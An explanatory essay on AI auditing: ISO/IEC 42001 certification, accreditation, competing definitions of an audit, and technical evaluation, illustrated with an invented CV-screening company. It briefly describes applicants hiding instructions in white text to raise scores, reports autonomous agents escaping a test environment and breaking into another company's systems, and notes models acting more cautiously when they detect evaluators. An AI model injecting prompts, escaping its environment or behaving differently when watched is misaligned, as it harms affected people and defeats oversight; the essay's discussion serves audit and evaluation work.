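# What counts as an AI audit, and what ISO/IEC 42001 certification adds

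## Standards, certificates and accreditation

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses one, against criteria set in advance. Companies, regulators and researchers also use the term more loosely, for anything from a table of error rates by ethnic group to a week of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Since 2023, another candidate for the term has been certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. A company that meets the standard's requirements can obtain a certificate and show it to customers.

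The value of that certificate depends partly on a system that is far older than modern AI and also covers car factories, food producers and medical laboratories. The people who run it use words precisely, and some terms, such as "audit", "certification" and "third party", have meanings that a newcomer would not guess.

### What a standard is and who writes it

The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) defines a standard as a document that sets out requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Following a standard is voluntary unless something such as a law, contract or public tender requires it. As expected of a business group, the Chamber favours "market-driven" standards and wants governments to refer to existing standards more often and write fewer technical rules of their own. It concedes that committees often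 work slowly compared with the pace of AI development, and that some participants use standards projects to advance their own policy or trade interests.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known international standards. Their members are national bodies, normally one per country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. These bodies take part through technical committees, each with its own field, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). ISO and IEC handle computing together in Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), whose AI subcommittee, SC 42, developed ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 first met in Beijing in 2018. ANSI runs its secretariat, and around forty countries are full members.

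Other organisations write AI standards too. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, develops its standards through its own working groups instead of national delegations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US government. Its AI documents can arise from presidential executive orders and US law, which the Chamber gives as one reason they may overlap with international standards. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards at the European Commission's request to support the EU's AI Act. An ISO or IEEE standard gains the same legal role in Europe only if the European bodies adopt it.

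### Requirements and guidance

Some standards state what an organisation must do, and others only advise. ISO and IEC mark the difference with verbs. Their rulebook for certification bodies, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17021-1, 2015), uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. An auditor can check whether a company has met a requirement, but cannot fail it for not following a recommendation.

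*It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (ANSI, 2010) contrasts two ISO standards. ISO 9001, on quality management, contains requirements that certification bodies audit companies against. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, contains only guidance, so companies cannot be certified to it. A company that advertises an ISO 26000 certificate has either misunderstood the standard or is trying to mislead its customers.

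SC 42 has produced both kinds. ISO/IEC 42001 states requirements, while ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. A company may well use that guidance to set up the risk management that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but of the two, only ISO/IEC 42001 can lead to a certificate.

### Products and management systems

In a crash test, engineers drive a particular car model into a barrier at a set speed and compare readings from sensors in the dummies with fixed limits. ISO 9001 sets requirements for how the organisation that builds the car manages quality, including how it handles complaints, how it audits itself and what its managers do with the results. An ISO 9001 auditor could check these processes without learning how the car behaves in a collision.

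ISO, which publishes the standard, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) told buyers in *Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* that the standard's requirements apply to the management system, not to the products. Until 2026, IAF was the world association of the bodies that oversee certifiers. A certificate should give confidence that the company can consistently supply products that meet customers' requirements and the law. It does not ensure that every product will do so, or imply that the product is better than a competitor's. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, also from IAF and ISO, warns that a company with a certified food safety system may still have to recall its products, and that the food itself is not certified.

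Management-system standards still have some use. A crash test on one car gives little assurance about the ten-thousandth car off the line, whereas a factory with working controls is more likely to build that car like the first. The argument has some force for AI, since developers keep changing their models and a test result describes only the version tested. But ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 9001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work, not for the product itself. According to ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates among other things that a management system can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", and the organisation sets those objectives itself.

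### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), provides the formal definitions. Its umbrella term, *conformity assessment*, means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. This can apply to almost anything, including a product, service, body of data, claim, person or organisation.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that looks for fractures in X-ray images. *Testing* determines one or more characteristics of the software by a set procedure. A laboratory might run it on 5,000 images for which doctors already know the answer and count the fractures it misses. The main result is a number, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough. *Inspection* includes that decision. An inspector examines the software and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general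 ones. For example, an expert might examine the software as the hospital has installed it and conclude that the installation meets a general requirement of safe use.

*Verification* confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true. If the supplier says it tried the software on patients from five hospitals, a verifier would ask for the records. *Validation* can establish only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Software engineers use both words in other senses, which adds to the confusion.

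ISO and IEC separate gathering evidence from the steps that follow: a review of the evidence, a decision, and then an *attestation*, the formal statement that the object fulfils the requirements. A supplier's attestation about its own software is a *declaration*, while an attestation by an independent body is a *certification*. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the assurance an attestation gives is not by itself a legal guarantee. *Accreditation* is also an independent attestation, but its object is the body that does the checking. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory, inspector or certification body is competent and impartial and works consistently.

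"First", "second" and "third party" describe who carries out an assessment. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that supplies the object or is itself the object, here the software company. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the object, such as the hospital. ISO and IEC also count consumer groups as second parties, along with regulators that enforce product law to protect the public. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user.

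ISO/IEC 17000 classes an internal audit as first-party even when an outside consultant carries it out on the company's behalf and under its control. By the same reasoning, a security firm does first-party work when it attacks an AI model on the developer's instructions, within limits that the developer sets and can change, however skilled and honest its staff are. Payment by the client does not by itself make the work first-party. Companies pay the bodies that certify them, but ISO and IEC class those bodies as third parties because they are supposed to make their decisions free of the client's control.

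### Who checks whom, and who pays

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. It also does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Separate certification bodies, many of them commercial companies, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies and each other.

| Who is under examination | Who examines it | Against what | Who pays |
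|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation that wants a certificate | A certification body | A management-system standard, such as ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation pays the certification body |
| A certification body | An accreditation body, usually the national one | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with additions for particular fields | The certification body pays the accreditation body |
| An accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies, as peers | ISO/IEC 17011 | Mostly the accreditation bodies themselves |

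The payment in the first row is the obvious weak point. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that a certification body's reliance on revenue from its clients is a potential threat to its impartiality. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. This conflict can't be removed without changing who pays, so the standard requires certification bodies to manage it. A certification body must identify threats to its impartiality, show how it eliminates or minimises them, and document any remaining risk. Its top management must then decide whether that risk is acceptable. The standard also names a "self-review" threat, which arises if a certification body audits a management system that it helped to set up as a consultant. The certification body must refuse to certify a client if their relationship poses an unacceptable threat to impartiality, as when a subsidiary asks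 its parent company for a certificate.

Accreditation gives customers an independent check on the certification body. Accreditation bodies assess whether it has competent staff, sound procedures and adequate safeguards against bias. For AI management systems, they can also use ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 wrote to supplement the general requirements for certification bodies. The national accreditation body in the United Kingdom is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and one of the main ones in the United States is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Accreditation bodies normally operate on a non-profit basis, according to IAF's *FAQ*, and some derive their authority from government.

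At the top, accreditation bodies evaluate one another. No higher authority oversees them, so confidence in the chain ultimately depends on their willingness to find fault with each other. An accreditation body that passes peer evaluation can join an agreement under which the other members treat its accreditations as equivalent to theirs. UKAS describes the aim as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". Two associations, IAF for certification and a sister organisation for laboratories, ran these agreements at world level until 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced them both. The launch notice, IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), promised that existing accreditations would stay valid and that peer evaluation would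 continue as before.

The current revision of ISO 9001 shows how a change to a standard passes from accreditation bodies to certification bodies and then to the organisations they certify. Each level must satisfy the one above before it can pass the change down. ISO published the new edition on 16 September 2026, and Global ACI issued a timetable for a three-year transition the same day. Accreditation bodies have until 31 March 2027 to get ready to assess certification bodies against the new edition. Certification bodies must submit their declarations and supporting evidence by 30 June 2027, and accreditation bodies must decide on them by 30 September. From 31 March 2028, organisations seeking their first accredited certificate can obtain one only for the new edition.

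All of this applies only to certification bodies that choose to be accredited. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, and ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the decision to the certification body. ISO cautions that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but its customers lack the outside check on its competence and need some other reason to trust it. Two certificates that name the same standard can therefore deserve quite different amounts of confidence. One way to check a certificate is to look it up in CertSearch, an online database that includes only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

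The roles are also less separate in practice than in the table. BSI is the United Kingdom's national standards body and also sells certification. ANSI is the US member of ISO, runs the secretariat of SC 42 and, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*, wholly owns ANAB. A customer who wants to know how independent a certificate is should therefore check who owns each organization as well as what role it has, although these overlaps are not evidence of biased decisions.

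The word "audit" is used at every level, with different meanings. ISO/IEC 17000 uses it for any process of gathering information about an object, such as a product or a management system, and evaluating that information objectively against requirements set in advance. ISO/IEC 17021-1 uses it as shorthand for a third-party certification audit. When a company announces that its AI has "passed an audit", customers cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone examined a model, the company's procedures or both.

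## What makes an examination an audit

AI auditors took the word "audit" from accounting, quality management and research on racial discrimination, and each field uses it differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls AI audits "poorly defined" and warns that a company's claim to have had one is hard to verify, whoever did the work.

### Definitions in use

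Auditors of management systems use ISO 19011, whose fourth edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), appeared in May. Like ISO/IEC 17000, it treats an audit as an objective comparison of evidence with requirements, which it calls *audit criteria*. It adds that the process must be systematic, independent and documented. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Comparing evidence with a criterion produces a *finding* of conformity or nonconformity, and the auditor weighs all the findings to reach a *conclusion*. The new edition keeps the 2018 definition, and the main changes, according to ISO, concern remote auditing.

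In financial auditing, an accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion for investors and lenders who cannot inspect the books themselves. The opinion can offer one of two levels of confidence. For *reasonable assurance*, the higher level, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts give a fair picture. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and reports only whether anything they found suggests the accounts are wrong. Neither level is a guarantee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job auditors do.

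The social-science *audit study* is an experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version, researchers send equivalent CVs to real employers under names such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", which suggest a white or a Black applicant. They assign the names at random, so a gap in the replies points to race as the cause. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to online platforms. They sketched five designs, ranging from reading a platform's code to running "sock puppets", programs that pose as users, and acknowledged that some of these fit the word "audit" only loosely. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one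 company, which is likely to resist.

Both senses still appear in current research. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes auditing as an experimental method for finding discrimination. It also cites the framework of the UK's data protection regulator, in which an audit is a thorough evaluation of an organisation's procedures, records and activities.

Brundage and colleagues wrote their definitions for developers of the most capable AI systems. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. *Assessment* covers both. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims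 to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. *Frontier AI auditing* also requires the auditor to be a rigorous third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and would benefit if developers had to buy more such work.

Researchers who study algorithmic accountability use a broader definition. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit in *AI auditing* as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with the stated or implied aim of holding someone to account. They found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that fitted this definition. They excluded abstract studies of fairness or safety, which examined no real system and had no prospect of holding anyone to account.

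These definitions suggest five candidate conditions: stated criteria, sufficient evidence, independence, competence and a conclusion that others can rely on. We can test them on an invented company, Pinfold, which has 40 employees and sells software that scores job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100. Employers invite the highest scorers to interview. The software runs on a large language model that Pinfold licenses from a bigger developer. Pinfold promises in its brochure that men and women with the same qualifications have the same chance, and it puts the words "independently audited" on its website.

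### Stated criteria

If an auditor visits Pinfold without criteria and reports after a week that the tool is "broadly fair", nobody can say what would have counted as unfair. The same problem arises, less visibly, if the auditor chooses a measure of fairness after seeing the results, because there are many such measures and the tool will probably do well on one of them.

AI, however, has few agreed criteria. For example, there is no standard limit on how many good applicants a CV-screening tool may wrongly reject. An auditor working from a fixed list can also miss a serious fault that nobody thought to include. *Data Patching* (2026), a study of how public services use people's data, notes that a formal audit can miss problems with accuracy, disability or applicants' experience, depending on the standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and adjust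 the scope as issues emerge, so that they do more than confirm the measures a company has picked.

These are good objections to poor criteria and to letting the company choose them, but they do not show that an audit can do without criteria. Criteria need not be official or widely accepted. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that where formal standards are missing, auditors inside a company should use its own published AI principles, although they acknowledged that critics find such principles vague. A company's claims can also serve as criteria. An auditor could draw a criterion from Pinfold's brochure, for example that selection rates for matched CVs with men's and women's names differ by no more than two percentage points, and write it down before looking at any results. If she then notices that the tool marks down people who took time off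 through illness, she can report that as an observation, or add a criterion and collect fresh evidence on it.

Home-made criteria do make audits harder to compare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of large online platforms, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that each auditor translates the legal duties into its own metrics, so their conclusions about different platforms cannot be compared. An employer choosing between Pinfold and a competitor would face the same problem.

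An agreed standard solves this only if its wording is precise. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied ASB 018, a US standard for testing software that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Crime laboratories must test such software before they use it in casework. The researchers treated five laboratories' published test reports as audits and judged that all five could count as compliant. The standard's drafters had wanted each laboratory to restrict its use of the software based on the failures it observed, but the five laboratories avoided describing errors as failures in their reports and set no such restrictions. ASB 018 allowed this because its requirements were to "address" or "consider" various matters, which laboratories could do with little or no testing. These reports show that a criterion is of little use unless some possible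 result would fail it, though five reports from one field cannot show how common the problem is.

### Evidence and access

ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Auditors rarely have the time or money to look at everything, so they work from samples. The sample size they need depends on what they want to conclude.

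Say an auditor feeds Pinfold's tool CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and it selects 30% of those with a man's name and 24% of those with a woman's. The usual 95% margin of error for the gap between two such rates is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of CVs in each group. With 1,000 CVs in each group, the margin is about four points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a six-point gap. With 50 in each group it is about 17 points, and the same gap shows almost nothing. (The formula treats the groups as separate samples. An analysis that used the pairing would usually do a little better.)

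There is more dispute about whether an auditor needs information that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues include access to such information in their definition of frontier AI auditing, arguing that public information is often misleading and that a developer may use its riskiest systems only in-house, where outsiders cannot test them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that sending a model inputs and observing its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Accounting offers a precedent. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept their manual procedures and worked "around the computer". After a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new US law on corrupt payments in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had more reason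 to examine those systems directly.

Sandvig and colleagues argued that reading an algorithm may reveal little. Its code is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and a program's behaviour depends on the data it processes as well as on its code. It can be more useful to run inputs through the system and examine the outputs.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor's own network was. In a task that involved estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and a larger network helped more than seeing the internals. In another task, the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another,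 and access to the internals was decisive. Both tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a commercial product, but the general pattern is plausible. An outsider can measure how a tool treats the inputs she sends, as long as she has grounds to trust the answers.

Whether an audit needs non-public access therefore depends on the conclusion it has to support. A tester with no access to Pinfold's records can establish that its tool favours men's names, but not that Pinfold tested each version before release or deleted old CVs on time. An auditor who reads only the records cannot tell how the tool treats names.

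### Independence and competence

ISO's definition calls an audit "independent" but includes internal audits, because the word means independent of the activity being examined. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011 said internal auditors should be independent of the function they audit "if practicable", and that small organisations might not manage this. With 40 employees, Pinfold could struggle to find someone who understands the tool but didn't help build it.

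A paper by Raji and colleagues, eight of whose nine authors worked at Google, made the main case for internal auditing of AI. External auditors tend to arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people, and usually see only its outputs. An internal team can look at the training data and earlier versions of the model, follow the product through development, and advise the company to abandon it. But the paper acknowledges that internal auditors are employees who report mainly to colleagues. Brundage and colleagues stress the conflict of interest. A developer judges whether its system is safe enough while it races competitors to release it, and may press its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early.

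Both arguments are sound, and they concern different audiences. Pinfold's managing director may have good reason to trust a frank report from her own compliance manager. An employer has less reason to trust it, because Pinfold wants to sell the employer the tool and can decide what the employer sees.

The usual labels hide these differences. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract with the target "internal", including the firms that platforms hire as "independent auditors" under the Digital Services Act. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, uses "third-party" for journalists, researchers and others who have no such contract. A certification body that Pinfold pays is a third party in ISO's terms, an internal auditor in Birhane's, and not a third party in AI Now's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) replaces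 the labels with grades. The lowest is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line and then a separate organisation that the company pays. The highest is an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access.

The same paper raises a newer problem, which arises when the auditor is itself an AI system. If it runs on the same language model as the tool it checks, it is likely to share the tool's blind spots. Let the tool miss a fault with probability p_A and the auditor miss it with probability p_B, and let ρ be the correlation between the two misses. The probability that both miss it is

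p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

If two systems each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. That rises to 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, even though each system still misses 10%.

Competence is harder for an outsider to judge than independence. ISO defines it as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so it depends on the task. Checking Pinfold's selection rates takes a statistician, while checking its complaints procedure takes someone who knows how such procedures fail. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended formally evaluating algorithmic auditors and potentially accrediting them. A credential would help an employer who has never heard of the auditor. But a compulsory credential would exclude many academics and journalists, who can instead demonstrate competence by publishing their methods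 and data so that others can repeat the work.

### A conclusion others can rely on

An audit has to state whether its criteria were met, rather than leave readers to interpret a table of measurements, and give enough detail for people who were not there to judge that conclusion. Jin and colleagues found that the DNA software reports also failed on this point, because they left out details readers would need to verify their claims. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, and want a report to state its level of assurance, its scope, its reasoning and the conditions under which its conclusion holds. Those conditions matter more for AI than for most products, since a developer can change a system within days of the audit. A report on Pinfold's tool should name the version tested and the underlying language model.

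Even outside investigators may reach only limited conclusions, as a recent investigation at OpenAI shows. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation gave the public more than OpenAI's own account on those seven questions, but no basis for judging the company's safety practices in general.

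Some researchers would also require that someone answer for the results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) holds that an audit supports accountability and that accountability must include sanctions. That is reasonable to demand of a regulator but works badly in a definition. Whether anyone acts on a report depends on courts, customers and the press, often long after the auditor has finished, and a careful examination would still be an audit if they ignored it. Birhane and colleagues require only that an audit aim at accountability, and they found that only a subset of the audits they reviewed achieved it.

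### Six examinations of one tool

Imagine that Pinfold's tool goes through six examinations in a year.

The tool's engineers run it on 2,000 old CVs that experienced recruiters have already rated, and it agrees with the recruiters 87% of the time. This is a benchmark score. Nobody set a pass mark, and the engineers tested their own tool.

Pinfold then hires a security firm for a red-team exercise, a week of attempts to make the tool misbehave. The testers discover that an applicant can raise a CV's score by hiding instructions to the language model in white text on a white page. They give Pinfold a list of successful attacks, which is valuable to the engineers but does not compare the tool with any requirement. The exercise could have been part of an audit if Pinfold had first stated that hidden instructions in a CV must not affect its score.

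A consultant calculates that the tool selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women who applied to one large customer, so women's rate is 0.7 times men's. New York City's law on hiring tools uses the term "bias audit" for this kind of calculation. The ratio becomes a finding only when someone compares it with a limit, such as the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The consultant would also need to check that the customer's data were complete.

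The compliance manager, who did not work on the tool, reviews its development records against Pinfold's published AI principles and reports to the managing director. A journalist answers job advertisements from employers that use the tool. She sends 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, compares the results with the promise in the brochure, and publishes her method with the story. A certification body examines Pinfold's procedures against ISO/IEC 42001.

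The table applies four of the definitions to these examinations. Pinfold does not develop frontier AI, so the last column uses only the other conditions that Brundage and colleagues set for frontier AI auditing.

| Examination | ISO | Audit study, as in Sandvig and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | No | No | No | No, an evaluation |
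| Red-team exercise | No, without requirements | No | Only against a stated expectation | No, an evaluation |
| Bias calculation | Only against a stated limit | No, the applicants are not matched | Only against a stated expectation | Only if it checks a claim or standard using non-public records |
| Internal review | Yes, first-party | No | Yes, as the reviewer did not build the tool | No, not a third party |
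| Journalist's test | Yes, if systematic and documented | Yes | Yes, external | No, lacks non-public access |
| Certification | Yes, third-party | No | Doubtful, as it examines the company more than the tool | Yes, if the access is deep enough |

None of the six examinations is an audit under all four definitions. The journalist's test and the certification come closest, though they have almost nothing in common. The journalist knows how the tool treats names but has never seen Pinfold's offices, while the certification body knows who approves a new version but may never have run a CV through the tool.

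### Audit-washing

Pinfold could mean any of these examinations by "independently audited" on its website, and a hurried employer will probably assume the most demanding one. Critics call this *audit-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that a poorly designed or executed audit is at best meaningless, and at worst excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce. The company gets credit for work it hasn't done, and the false assurance makes it easier to keep using a bad system.

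The worry is realistic for DNA software. Jin and colleagues cite a US court that had to decide whether a jury could hear one program's results. The court counted the program's compliance with the relevant standards, including those of the body behind ASB 018, in favour of admitting them. The results may have been correct, but a judge who relies on compliance with ASB 018 may think the software has been tested more than it has.

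Reserving the word "audit" for work by accredited outsiders who have non-public access and follow a formal standard would exclude some of the most useful scrutiny that AI systems have received. Raji and colleagues describe an external audit of commercial facial-analysis systems that found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of an algorithm that predicts reoffending as an example of an audit. Under the strict definition, these companies could reply that nobody had properly audited their products.

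A formal standard would not stop audit-washing either, since the DNA laboratories had one and could claim to comply with it. There is also no single proven model to copy. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs vary widely. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

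The critics are right that the word "audit" needs limits, but those limits should depend more on what the examiner did than on what kind of organisation the examiner belongs to. A definition can require criteria that a system could fail, evidence that supports the conclusion, and a report that others can check, and still cover audits by journalists.

On this view, an audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria or claims, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. The examiner must be competent for the task and must not have done the work being examined. An outside examiner and non-public access are necessary only where the conclusion, or the people who will rely on it, require them. "Assessment" is still the general word for any activity that evaluates or verifies something about an AI system or the organisation behind it. Pinfold's benchmark score and red-team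 exercise are technical evaluations, which an auditor could use as evidence. The bias calculation is also a technical evaluation until someone sets a limit and checks the data. The internal review is an audit that Pinfold's managers can rely on. The journalist's test is an audit of one claim about the tool, and the certification body's examination is an audit of the company's management system.

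## Testing AI systems and examining organisations

The journalist tested Pinfold's tool, and the certification body audited Pinfold's management system. An examiner might also study the language model the tool is built on, or find out what happened to the applicants the tool turned down. Each of these examinations needs different skills and access, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

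### What an examiner can look at

A *model* is the trained network. Testers can measure how well it answers chemistry questions or check whether it will write malicious code. The *deployed system*, which customers use, consists of the model, Pinfold's instructions to it, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the screen that shows employers the ranking. The same model can behave well in one system and badly in another.

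The *effects on people* depend on what users do with the system. A biased tool may do little harm if recruiters ignore its scores, but if they never open a CV that scores below 60, a small error can keep someone from getting a job. Testers who stay in Pinfold's offices cannot see how recruiters use the scores. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at NIST that came closer to real use by including field testing. The researchers drew on annotated dialogues and on questionnaires that the testers filled in.

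*Governance* is how the organisation makes and checks its decisions. At Pinfold it includes who may approve a new version, what they must look at before approving it, and who reads the complaints.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, 2023) made a similar division, proposing three layers: governance audits of the companies that develop the models, model audits after initial training but before release, and application audits of the products that other companies build with them. Each layer was meant to inform the others, so that a model auditor who found a weakness could tell application auditors where to look. The scheme suits a chain like Pinfold's, in which one company trains a model and another turns it into a product. It suits today's largest developers less well, because they also build products, use unreleased models in-house and keep changing models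 after release.

Brundage and colleagues instead want the lead auditor of a frontier developer to combine evidence on its models and systems, its governance and, as a new element, its computing hardware. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has and how it uses them may notice an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues leave most questions about particular uses, such as hiring, to separate assessments, but argue that an audit of a company like Pinfold is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That claim is too strong for some conclusions, such as whether Pinfold's tool favours men's names. It is more convincing for rare or hidden behaviour, which Pinfold is unlikely to find by itself.

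### How technical evaluation works

Testers start a technical evaluation by choosing a property to measure. Pinfold's red team found that applicants could raise their scores by hiding instructions in white text. Suppose Pinfold announces that it has fixed the fault, and a customer hires testers to check. "Resistant to manipulation" is too vague to measure, so the testers need something they can count, such as the share of CVs whose score rises by more than five points when the testers add a hidden instruction.

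Testers of language models also have to decide whether to measure *capability*, meaning what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it, or *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie and still rarely lie to its users. Third-party tests of frontier models mostly concern capability, according to Brundage and colleagues, though tests of propensity are becoming more common.

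Next, the testers build the test by collecting 300 CVs like those the tool processes in practice, writing several kinds of hidden instructions, and deciding in advance what result would count as a failure. Building a benchmark for a language model involves the same work, with questions in place of CVs. If the answers are free text, they also have to be graded. Testers often use another language model for this, which adds a source of error.

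They then run the test with whatever access they have:

- With *black-box* access, testers send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary customer does.
- With *white-box* access, they can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and can modify it.
- *Grey-box* access lies in between. Testers see some of the internals, or can switch some of the safeguards off.

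The boundaries between levels of access are blurred. Brundage and colleagues classify access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words as black-box, while other researchers would call it grey-box. Listing what the testers could do is therefore more informative than naming the level of access. For example, a tester who wants to know the worst a model could do needs a version without its safety training and filters. Otherwise she measures the safeguards and the capability together, and cannot tell what would happen if the safeguards failed.

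Developers have reason to refuse deeper access because a leak could give competitors their methods or give criminals a model. One answer is a secure environment where the auditor can test the model without copying it and the developer cannot watch the tests. The software project OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

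Finally, the testers have to interpret the score. Say none of the 300 hidden instructions works. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

p ≈ 3/n,

so the tool could still fail on about 1% of such CVs. A job applicant usually gets one try. Someone attacking a chatbot can keep going, and the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. The same test result could be reassuring for Pinfold and alarming for the chatbot's developer.

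### Why a good score can mislead

The arithmetic above assumes that the test measures the right thing. Pinfold's engineers found that their tool agreed with experienced recruiters 87% of the time. If those recruiters preferred men, a tool that copied their preference would score well. The benchmark measures agreement with recruiters, but Pinfold's customers want to find good employees. Researchers call this kind of mismatch a problem of *construct validity*. *Ecological validity* concerns whether a result carries over from the test to ordinary use. A tool might do well on neatly formatted CVs from an archive but badly on phone photographs of printed ones.

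*Contamination* inflates scores in a different way. Benchmark questions often end up on the web, where developers collect their training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and testers cannot tell from the score that the extra eight points came from memorisation. They can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

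Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, this is no longer visible in newer models, so testers cannot rely on reading the reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised someone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do when they do not expect to be watched. Steinhardt objects that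 this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so an auditor would want to check test results against real usage and also test situations that have not yet come up.

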